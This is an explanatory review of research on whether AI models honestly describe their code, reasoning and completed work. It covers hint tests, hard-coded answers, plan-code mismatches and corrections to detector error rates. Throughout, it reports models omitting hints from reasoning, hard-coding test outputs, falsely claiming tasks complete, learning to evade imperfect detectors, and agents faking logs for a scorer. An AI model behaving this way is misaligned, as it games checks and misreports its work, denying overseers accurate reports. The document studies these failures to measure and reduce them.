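Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for these keywords. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint afterwards. A user who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint, much as users who read only a coding agent's reports missed about half of what had happened.

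Researchers have also repeated the test on newer closed models. All thirty models in the new test, including ten Claude, ten GPT and four Gemini models, still switched to wrong answers in response to hints. Anthropic had reported that some newer Claude models hardly used the hints any more, which would have left little to measure. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than the models in the 2025 experiment, although Claude Fable 5 did so more often than the other Claude models in the new test. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint but rarely acknowledged it, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful.

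All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact, because a model may switch to the correct answer after solving the problem on its second attempt and so have no hint to acknowledge. After the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the median gap fell to 19 points.

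For all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the full reasoning may still have mentioned it. Only the developer can check, by comparing the summary with the full reasoning as a programmer compares a comment with code. Scores based on summaries therefore aren't comparable with scores based on full reasoning.

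### What each measurement counts as a failure

| | Comment check | Hint test |
|---|---|---|
| What the text is about | What the code does | How the model reached its answer |
| Can people observe it? | Yes, by reading or running the code | No, but they can infer one cause by adding and removing the hint |
| What counts as failure | The code contradicts a claim in the comment | The answer follows the hint and the reasoning doesn't acknowledge it |
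| Does omission count? | No | Yes, if the reasoning omits the hint |
| Result for vague text | Passes | Fails |
| Cases it can score | Any comment that makes a checkable claim | Only answers that the hint changed |

The two kinds of score can't be compared, because omissions count against reasoning but not against comments. If they counted against comments too, nearly every comment would fail, and if they were ignored in reasoning, a model could pass the hint test by never mentioning the hint. Kang and colleagues found false statements in a fifth of GPT-4's comments, and Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint three-quarters of the time, but these results don't show that models describe code better than they describe their reasoning.

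In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test on similar grounds. They argue that it confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A model's computation happens in many places at once, so a readable account must leave most of it out. Using three small models, they collected chains of thought that had failed the hint test and applied other tests to them. In one of these tests, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. For the smallest Llama model with a hint from a professor, this changed the answer in about 20% to 40% of cases, so the model had been relying on some of those chains of thought even though they didn't mention the professor.

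They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would acknowledge the hint. If n sampled responses follow the hint and c of them acknowledge it, the chance is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, it came close to 90% with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one success almost always rises with more attempts. If each response had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, independently of the others, 16 responses would give an 89% chance that at least one did. A user normally reads one response. For hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra responses made little difference.

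Still, some omissions matter more than others. Reasoning can't mention every small influence on an answer, but in a hint test the omitted influence changed the answer. The hint's effect is probably the most useful fact the reasoning could include for someone deciding whether to trust that answer.

### One hard-coded function, four outcomes

A program can pass its tests without performing its intended task. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) defines hard-coding as code that takes its answers from the test cases instead of computing them. Such code may check for the test inputs and look up the expected outputs, or return the same expected output for every input.

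In this invented example, a user asks for a function that calculates postage at 5.00 plus 2.20 per kilogram. The only test checks that a 12-kilogram parcel costs 31.40. The model writes:

```python
def shipping_cost(kg):
    return 31.40
```

The function passes the test, but it also charges 31.40 for a 3-kilogram parcel, which should cost 11.60. To get evidence on whether the model took 31.40 from the test, a researcher could change the test to expect 40.00 and have the model write the function again several times. If it usually wrote "return 40.00", the test was evidently determining the result.

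The comment above the function can be accurate or inaccurate, and the reasoning before it can be faithful or unfaithful:

| Comment | Reasoning | Comment accurate? | Reasoning faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 31.40 for any weight. | The test expects 31.40, so I'll return that. | Yes | Yes |
| Returns 31.40 for any weight. | Postage doesn't depend on weight, so a constant will do. | Yes | No |
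| Charges 5.00 plus 2.20 per kilogram. | The test expects 31.40, so I'll return that. | No | Yes |
| Charges 5.00 plus 2.20 per kilogram. | I'll multiply the weight by 2.20 and add 5.00. | No | No |

A comment detector could catch the comment that describes the tariff, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. It should not flag "Returns 31.40 for any weight", because the code does that. This second comment is useful even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because a programmer can see from it that the function ignores the weight and must be wrong. The programmer can then fix the function without knowing why the model wrote it that way.

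The accurate comment is the same whether the model misunderstood the tariff or copies expected values whenever a test reveals them, so predicting whether the model would do the same thing elsewhere requires knowing the real reason. Clearer instructions about postage might help with a misunderstanding but would do little to stop the copying.

### A training experiment with lookup tables

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes an experiment in which models hard-coded answers, much as in the last row of the table, but the experiment scored their reasoning rather than their comments. Small Gemma models were trained to repair faulty programs and rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to pass nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of a hidden set. Many of their programs were lookup tables of the visible test cases. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost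 never revealed the hard-coding.

In one problem, the program had to determine whether a small pattern appeared in a larger grid. The prompt told the model not to hard-code the test inputs. In its reasoning, the model listed unusual inputs and recommended sliding a window across the grid to compare each part with the pattern. But its final program compared the input with the eight visible test cases and returned the stored answer for the one that matched.

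When a model's reasoning describes a sliding window and its program doesn't have one, a reader can catch the mismatch without knowing anything about the model's internal activity. The mismatch is also evidence about faithfulness, because the reasoning has left out whatever led to the method in the code. Reasoning that matches the code isn't necessarily faithful, since it may still give a false reason for the code or may have had no influence on it.

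The researchers then changed the training so that only the reasoning text contributed directly to parameter updates. The models still hard-coded answers, but their reasoning usually included the lookup table. The main measure counted any reasoning with such a table as disclosing the shortcut. In the printed examples, though, the reasoning introduces the table as a "corrected version" of the program. A monitor looking for lookup tables would notice the shortcut, but a reader who believed the description would think the model had fixed the bug.

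A model can follow a user's hint even when it writes code to solve the problem. In an experiment with GPT-4o, users suggested wrong answers to mathematics questions, which the model solved by writing and running Python. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.7%, about as much as when it reasoned in ordinary language. When it adopted the suggested answer, its code was usually right but it misreported the result. In one case the code calculated a probability of about 0.0452, and the model presented this as the fraction 51/3448, which matched the suggested answer but equals about 0.015. A reader could catch the false conversion with a calculator, but finding out that the user's suggestion had caused it required asking the question again without the suggestion.

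### When a comment gives a reason

Suppose the comment on the postage function reads "Returns 31.40 for any weight because the carrier charges a flat rate." The first half accurately describes the code. The second half is false, but a programmer can tell this only from the tariff in the user's request, not from the function. A detector that compares the comment only with the code could not catch the error.

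Suppose the request had said the carrier charges a flat rate of 31.40. The function would be correct, and every statement in the comment would be true. The model might still have copied the number from the test without using the request. "Because" can introduce either a fact that justifies the code or the cause of the model's choice. Here the comment correctly justifies the code, but what caused the model's choice is unknown.

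*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test causes of this kind in a chain of thought. A researcher changes a factor in the prompt that the reasoning presents as decisive, then checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The same method would work for comments. If the researcher changed the flat rate in the request to 35.00 and left the test alone, a model that relied on the request would return 35.00, and one that relied on the test would still return 31.40. The result could vary between attempts, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment.

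This procedure makes a comment check similar to a hint test. The expected value in the test acts as the hint, and the reason in the comment acts as the chain of thought. The procedure takes far more work than reading the code, and it shows only which of the tested factors mattered. The model could have used both the request and the test when they agreed, then followed only one when the researcher made them conflict.

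Most comments don't raise this problem, because they only describe what the code does. Comments that explain a choice are more common in some models' code than in others', so a study of stated reasons would need to score them separately. Otherwise a model could get a high accuracy score from hundreds of correct descriptions even if its few explanations were wrong.

### Whether the code follows the plan

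When a model plans a program in its reasoning, researchers can check whether the program implements the plan. The plan is like a docstring that the model writes before the function body, except that the model can openly abandon the plan before it writes the final version.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a check to build a test for reward models, which score outputs during training. They had a model generate 50 pairs of reasoning and code for each programming problem, and GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning was sound and whether the code implemented the plan. They discarded pairs whose code didn't implement the plan, and two of the researchers checked the rest by hand. Before the two resolved their disagreements, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.769.

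They needed this filter because passing tests is an unreliable sign of good reasoning. A sound plan can lead to a program that fails because of a missing library import, and flawed reasoning can produce a program that passes by luck. They call this mismatch the "Reasoning-Implementation Gap".

The training method in *ReCode* doesn't include the same check. The reward for each response is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\, R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

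where the first term rewards the right layout, the second is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the third scores the reasoning but counts only if the code passes. The reward model that produces the third score receives the problem and the reasoning, but not the code. Fan and colleagues say that this gate enforces consistency between reasoning and solution, but a model could earn full marks with an excellent description of one algorithm and a correct implementation of another. Training improved a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on programming tests from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% when the reward ignored the reasoning. These scores measure whether the code works, so they can't show whether it followed the plan more often.

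*Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured agreement between plan and code. Models were asked to speed up short C programs that each had a known opportunity for improvement, such as moving a repeated calculation out of a loop. Nine reasoning models committed to the expected improvement in 89.5% to 96.3% of their reasoning texts. The study counted only explicit commitments, since a model may mention a technique and then reject it.

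They then checked in two ways whether the final code contained the improvement. A program that examined the code's structure found the improvement missing in 24% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. An LLM judge found it missing in 7% to 28%. The program probably overcounts, because it can miss an improvement that the model implemented in an unusual way.

The two methods also disagreed about which cases had failed, with Cohen's kappas of 0.04 to 0.25. For the model QwQ-32B, the two failure rates were almost identical, at 24.4% and 23.8%, but the kappa was only 0.08. This implies that only about 7% of cases failed under both methods, so fewer than a third of the cases flagged by one were also flagged by the other. Lu and colleagues treat their figures as an exploratory range. Measuring agreement between plan and code was difficult even though both are visible text, because there was no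 definition of agreement precise enough for two checkers to apply in the same way.

Lu and colleagues call code "faithful" if it works and contains the intended improvement. This definition covers only the output, not how the model produced it. They leave whether changing the plan would change the code to future work. Pan and colleagues tested that question with comments.

### Whether reasoning text explains the model

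Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimate that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. They consider this unsafe, because a convincing explanation can hide the factor that decided the answer. Their evidence includes hint tests and silent corrections. For example, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. A reader can see from the contradiction that something is missing, but the text doesn't show how the model arrived at 13.

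An explanation that doesn't match the model's reasoning can still be useful for checking the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a medical model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases but explains it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can use the explanation to verify the diagnosis even though the model didn't reason that way. Similarly, a programmer can check a function against an accurate comment. But Barez and colleagues warn that this kind of explanation can hide a systematic bias. A doctor who checked one diagnosis would have no reason to suspect that the model was copying, or that it would fail on a patient unlike those in its training data. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication, but gathering additional evidence before treating them as explanations of the model.

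METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues for a weaker requirement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. If a task is too complex for a model to do without writing things down, the important steps should appear in the text, whether or not the model describes them honestly. The hints METR copied from the earlier tests were so simple that every model it tried could use them without written reasoning.

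METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems that had whole-number answers, so the models couldn't easily guess. It kept problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, then gave the model a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues required work, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have hidden both the clue and the steps it took to use it.

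This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which reasoning passes if it mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7. The reasoning passes because it includes the calculation, but it would fail the standard for comments because the statement about the dream is false. METR's definition is suitable for detecting the use of a clue, but not for checking whether a model's statements about itself are true.

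Detection worked well even when the reasoning didn't acknowledge the clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the reasoning without seeing the clue, and recognised 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used one. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the model hadn't. As with comment detectors, the reliability of an alarm depends on how common the behaviour is. If a model used a clue in one run out of 100, about four alarms in five would be false. Models often ignored the clues, so METR had to use an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues. The prompt may also have made the models more willing to mention the clues, although the results held up under some attempts to make them conceal their reasoning.

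METR and Barez et al. disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez et al. accept that written reasoning can be useful without matching every internal step, and METR warns against taking such reasoning at face value. In the postage example, METR's approach would work well if the model had to write out how it got the answer from the tests. But copying one number from a test takes no written reasoning, so this is the kind of shortcut a model could most easily leave out of its chain of thought.

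Pres and colleagues argue for training models so that their outputs agree with one another. They propose a function φ that is 0 when related outputs are consistent and −1 when they aren't. In one version, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, 𝓛 for the ordinary training objective, and λ for the weight given to consistency. They include chain-of-thought faithfulness as an example, along with a model's estimates of its own accuracy. People often don't need to know the right answer to see that two outputs conflict, so this kind of training could use questions for which nobody has an answer key.

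Pres and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's descriptions to match its behaviour and changing its behaviour to match its descriptions. They don't discuss code comments, but comments would fit their scheme well, since running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. For the postage function, training could produce either a comment that discloses the constant or code that applies the tariff. Both would get a φ of 0. Only the ordinary objective, for example one that includes tests with other weights, would favour the correct function.

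A model trained for agreement can also achieve it in unhelpful ways. Pres and colleagues mention overly cautious models that avoid contradicting themselves by saying little, which for comments would mean vague wording. They recommend combining the consistency term with rewards for helpful and specific answers. Even then, training comments to match code would reward the model only for reading its own code correctly. Rewarding true statements about causes would require changing the stated cause and observing how the model behaves, as in their test for chains of thought.

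### Measuring both in the same models

Existing scores can't show whether models that write accurate comments also reason more faithfully. Young's hint tests and the plan-and-code tests from Lu and colleagues have only one model in common, QwQ-32B. It acknowledged 56.3% of hints and failed to carry out roughly a quarter of its plans. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* covers both reasoning and code but doesn't score comments.

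A direct comparison could use programming tasks in which some visible tests have wrong expected values. A researcher would have each model write a commented function with and without the wrong value, and find the cases in which the value changed the code. For those cases, the researcher would run the function to check whether the comment is accurate, and read the reasoning to check whether the model acknowledged the test. Each function would fall into one of the four combinations in the table above, and the counts would show whether the two kinds of failure tend to occur together.

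Comment accuracy and chain-of-thought faithfulness may be only weakly related. A model can describe a finished function correctly by reading the code, which another model could do just as well. It could report that an expected value influenced the code only if it had some information about its own computation, or had at least written down what it was doing. But training that rewards honest reports in general might improve both. The researcher would also need the full reasoning, which outsiders can get from open models but not from most of the leading closed ones.

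## Estimating misreport rates and telling error from deceit

A detector misses some false claims and flags some true ones, so the share of claims it flags can be far from the share that are false. A researcher who has measured both error rates can correct for them. Finding out why the model was wrong takes separate tests.

### From alarms to a rate

Let p be the share of claims that are false, r the detector's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of true claims that it flags. The share of all claims that it flags, a, is then

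$$a = rp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{a-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies its use with LLM judges.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built for work reports, has a recall of 0.870 and a false-alarm rate of 0.022. On its test set, the raw share of alarms was close to the true rate of false claims, because the false alarms offset most of the false claims it missed.

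Missed false claims and false alarms no longer cancel out when false claims are rare. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 claims are false. FaithDetector would catch 87 of the 100 false claims, but it would also flag about 220 of the 9,900 true ones. Its precision would fall from 91% to about 28%, and it would flag 3.1% of all claims, three times the true rate.

The formula turns 3.1% back into 1% only if f is right. The estimate of f is based on about 42 false alarms among 1,872 true claims, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.7% to 3.0%. The corrected rate would be 1.7% at the lower bound and 0.1% at the upper bound. A researcher measuring a rare kind of misreport therefore has to label many true claims.

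The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per report. Reports in this test had about six scored claims each. If false alarms are independent, a report with six true claims has about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm, so estimating the share of inaccurate reports would require an f of 12%, not the per-claim rate of 2.2%.

Low recall makes the corrected rate less reliable, because dividing by r − f magnifies every error in a. The factor is about 1.2 for FaithDetector and more than 5 for a detector like CASCADE, which found only 21% of false comments. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor transaction agents, gives the example of a judge with a recall of about 0.2. If it flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the false-alarm rate. If it flags nothing, no correction can help, because it may be missing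 every defect.

### Correcting the pull request figure

Gong and colleagues flagged 1.7% of agents' pull requests as highly inconsistent with their descriptions. The inconsistent pull requests that their score caught make up a share of the total equal to a × precision, and also to p × recall. Setting these equal gives

$$p = \frac{a \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{1.75\% \times 0.742}{0.548} \approx 2.4\%$$

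This is unsafe because the precision comes from 600 labelled pull requests that Gong and colleagues chose to cover different agents, types of task and ranges of the score, rather than drawing them at random. As a result, the score flagged about 5.2% of the sample but only 1.7% of the full set, and precision changes with how common the problem is.

The same 600 labels support very different estimates, depending on which figures the researcher assumes will hold for the full set:

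| Figures taken from the sample | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| Recall of 54.8% and false-alarm rate of 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Precision of 74.2% and recall of 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Precision of 74.2%, and 3.3% of unflagged pull requests inconsistent | 4.6% |

With a large random sample, the three estimates would nearly agree. Gong and colleagues also tried a detector that uses an embedding model to turn text into vectors and then compares them. It flagged 60% of the full set, but the published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 65% of the consistent pull requests in the sample. The correction formula then gives a true rate of about −41%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same formula for a different task, replaces negative estimates with zero, which removes the impossible number but doesn't correct the problem with the sample.

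Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration weakens any claim about the absolute rate. A better estimate would multiply each stratum's inconsistency rate by its share of all 23,247 pull requests, then add up the results.

Chen and colleagues prefer another correction, prediction-powered inference. It takes the share the judge flagged in the full set and adds the difference, in the labelled sample, between the share people labelled positive and the share the judge flagged. They prove that with large samples its estimates vary less than those from the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it also requires a random sample. Applied to the pull requests, it would give a fourth estimate, 3.6%.

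The values of r and f may differ between models, which can distort comparisons. Suppose 20% of each model's claims are false, and a detector has a recall of 87% on the first model's errors and 60% on the second's. With a false-alarm rate of 2.2% for both, it would flag 19% of the first model's claims and 14% of the second's. The second model would look more accurate only because its errors were harder to detect. A fair comparison would use a separate random sample of labelled claims for each model.

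### Four innocent causes

According to its docstring, the retry function doubles the wait, but the wait is always one second. The model that wrote the docstring may have misread the code, lacked information, described an earlier version, or described a plan it didn't carry out. It may also have known the statement was false.

To test for misreading, a researcher can delete the docstring, give the function to the same model in a new session, and ask for several descriptions. If the model still describes a doubling wait, it probably can't read this loop correctly. If it describes a one-second wait, the error probably came from something in the original session.

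Comparing a model's descriptions of its own code with its descriptions of other code shows whether authorship affects accuracy. Two models could each write 200 functions and then describe all 400, without being told which model wrote each one. Because one model's functions may be harder to describe, the researcher should compare the two models' error rates on the same functions. If each model does worse than the other on the functions it wrote, the habits that led it to write an unusual line of code may also make it overlook that line. If authorship makes no difference, ordinary misreading is a better explanation for the errors.

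Missing context is easier to test, because the researcher can supply the missing files and see whether the error disappears. An agent's session log also shows what the agent had read. When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in sets of files, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% otherwise. Missing context therefore explains most of the missed defects. It doesn't explain why agents claimed to have read files they hadn't opened, since their own commands were in their context.

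Error is harder to tell from deceit when a model uses subagents, which are separate agents that do part of a task and report back to the main one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent could pass on a false statement without any sign in its own context that it was false.

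If a comment was true until a later edit to the code made it false, the researcher can find the earlier version and the edit. That version may exist only in the session log, because an agent may rewrite a function several times before committing it. In a related case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check applied to an older version and the new one hadn't started.

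If a model wrote a description before the code, it may have been describing a plan that it then didn't follow. This could well explain the error in the retry function's docstring, which the model wrote first. To test this, a researcher could have a model write several hundred functions with the description before the code and several hundred more with it after. If most of the errors disappear when the description comes last, unfulfilled plans were probably the main cause.

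A report written after the work can also describe a planned step as done. In another of Yang's cases, an agent reported adding tooltips in seven places, including a chart button. It had imported the tooltip code but never attached it to the button. The log already contained the correct answer when the agent wrote the report, so the plan explains where the claim came from but not why the agent failed to correct it.

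### Evidence of a knowing misreport

A model that honestly misreads its own work should make mistakes in both directions, sometimes describing finished work as unfinished. A researcher can therefore compare the number of errors that make the work look better with the number that make it look worse. The cases that Yang and colleagues classified don't allow this comparison because they came from users' complaints, and users have little reason to complain that an agent understated its work. Smyth and colleagues put every agent that had opened all the files into one category, whatever it wrote about its coverage, so their results don't show how often agents understated their work.

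Even a strong bias towards favourable misreports doesn't prove that the model knew they were false. An agent that finishes most tasks and writes "done" whenever it is unsure would make only favourable errors.

Asking the model directly provides another clue. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 large, loosely specified tasks. The model often stopped early and claimed to have finished, but when asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Greenblatt is unsure whether the model could readily access this information when it wrote the report.

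A cleaner test would be to copy the session just before the report and ask the copies a neutral question, such as which files they had left unread, without letting them run more commands. If nearly all the copies answered correctly but the original claimed a complete review, the information would have been available to the model when it wrote the report. That still wouldn't show that the model used the information in writing the claim.

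The researcher could also tell some copies of the model that a program will compare the report with the log, and tell others that nobody will check. A model that can't read the code should be wrong about equally often in both groups. A third group, told only to be careful, would show whether the warning merely made the model pay more attention.

The chain of thought occasionally shows whether a misreport was error or deceit. If a model writes in its reasoning that the tests failed and then reports that they passed, the misreport is knowing. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence of error, and it may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

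Some of the strongest evidence of deceit comes from agents that forged their own records. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Agents that expected the scorer to read their logs tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear signs of faked commands, which misreading doesn't explain. The case also shows that a log is reliable evidence only if the agent can't write to it freely.

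Greenblatt, however, hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and suspects that most overselling comes from habits learned in training. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways such habits could form. Graders may reward a convincing summary because they can't tell whether the agent did the work. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always does what it reports. Because finishing a task and claiming to have finished it would then always occur together in training, the agent would learn to claim completion and would keep doing so on harder tasks, even when it hadn't finished. Neither habit requires the model to represent the claim as false.

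### Whether agents notice their own bugs

An agent that doesn't know about a bug can claim in good faith that its code works. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents avoid bugs that nobody has told them about. The researchers collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change did its job but introduced a bug, and the second fixed it a median of 88 days later.

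In one real case, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognised virtual environments, which are folders containing a project's own copy of Python and its packages. The new method looked for a standard marker file. Environments made by the package manager conda didn't contain that file, so Pytest began collecting tests from installed packages.

Agents received only the first task. Patel and colleagues then ran the tests for that task and hidden tests for the later defect. On average, eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%. When agents were told about the defect, they fixed it 91.2% of the time, so their main difficulty was noticing it.

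Prompting Opus 5 to look ahead for problems raised its score by 11.3 percentage points, but such prompts often reduced success on the original task. Popular code-review instructions didn't help.

Many agents that wrote "everything works" after the benchmark's tasks would have been wrong without knowing it. In 129 of the 212 cases, the defect caused a wrong result rather than a crash or other error, so running the program might not have revealed it. However, agents aren't asked what they believe about their code, and the benchmark tests for defects that human programmers introduced, which may differ from those in an agent's own solution.

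### What developers measure

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work.

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes a test of honesty in code summaries. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates need the same correction as any from an imperfect judge. With FaithDetector's error rates, for example, they would become about 2.8% and 74%. Errors of that size wouldn't explain the difference between the models, but they would matter when estimating how often Fable 5 gives a dishonest summary.

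A low rate on one test may not carry over to another. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review test, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

The same card reports on Anthropic's everyday use of Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the report covers 886 internal sessions and describes six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A guess presented as fact can mislead a user even when it is right, so a test that counts only false statements would miss some of these cases.

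Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure, and more often follows instructions to state something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low. A single honesty score would hide the fact that these two behaviors changed in opposite directions.

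The rate of false completion claims can also fall because a model completes more tasks. Among the models that Smyth and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of all runs and Fable 5 in 39%. This gap does not show that Fable 5 is more honest, because it also opened every file in 47% of its runs, compared with 25% for Sonnet 5. When the review was incomplete, Fable 5 made the false claim in 74% of 53 runs and Sonnet 5 in 64% of 75, a difference that could be due to chance.

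OpenAI reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't show whether Astra's reports were more accurate than Sol's.

### Training models against a detector

A developer could use a detector's verdicts as a reward in training. The effect would depend on the score for making no claims. Suppose a model loses four points for every claim that FaithDetector flags and gains nothing for the others. It would lose an average of 0.09 points per true claim because of false alarms, so its best strategy would be to make no claims.

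Suppose instead that the model also gains one point for every claim that the detector accepts. The average reward for each kind of claim would then be:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector (recall 0.87, false-alarm rate 0.022) | +0.89 | −3.35 |
| A detector with recall 0.21 and the same false-alarm rate | +0.89 | −0.05 |

With the weaker detector, false claims carry almost no penalty. Recall also varies between types of claim, so training could teach a model to avoid false statements about return values, which tests can catch, while leaving its false statements about reasons or speed unchanged. The detector would then flag fewer claims, and a researcher who corrected the new flag rate using the old recall would overestimate the improvement.

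Rewarding every accepted claim also encourages padding. A model could earn points by stating in the retry function's docstring that the function takes a URL and contains a loop. To avoid this, a researcher could write questions about each function in advance, such as how many attempts it makes and how long it waits between them. A separate model would answer them using only the comment. Wrong answers would lower the comment's accuracy score, and questions it didn't answer would lower its completeness score.

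Yang and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for work reports. An evaluator would score three reports of the same work by an agent, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. In the tooltip case, an accurate report would still list the places the agent had updated and say that the chart button was unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error but hide the updates the agent did make.

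They also warn that a model may learn to evade an imperfect detector. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an LLM judge rose, but the predictions became no more accurate. Greenblatt describes a similar weakness in AI reviewers of agents' work. Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced these reviewers even when they were told to look for that exact type of cheating.

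Requiring evidence that a computer can run makes it harder for a model to score well without judging accurately. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether programs solve a given problem. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so a model rewarded only for its verdict could do well by rejecting nearly everything. In a trial run with that reward, the training score rose while accuracy on separate examples stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. A similar rule for comments could require a test for each claim about behaviour and check that the test distinguishes that behaviour from the alternatives. If a comment says that a wait time doubles, for example, the test should fail when the wait is constant.

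Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. In 2025, OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and directly rewarding honest admissions of failure.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after that work. When Smyth and colleagues tested three of them, the models left files unread in 219 of 300 reviews. In 48.4% of those 219 reviews, they claimed the review was complete, and in 93.6% they either made that claim or didn't disclose the unread files. These results don't rule out that the training helped, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. The test tasks were also long but possible, and a model that had learned to admit when a task was impossible might not admit that it had stopped early.

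Another experiment that Smyth and colleagues cite, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), suggests that honesty training may not transfer well between settings. Models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks began to misbehave more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

To measure how training with an honesty reward affects reports, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without. Both copies would then write reports on the same logs of unfinished work, so neither could produce a better report by finishing more of the task. The developer would need to count disclosed gaps as well as false claims.
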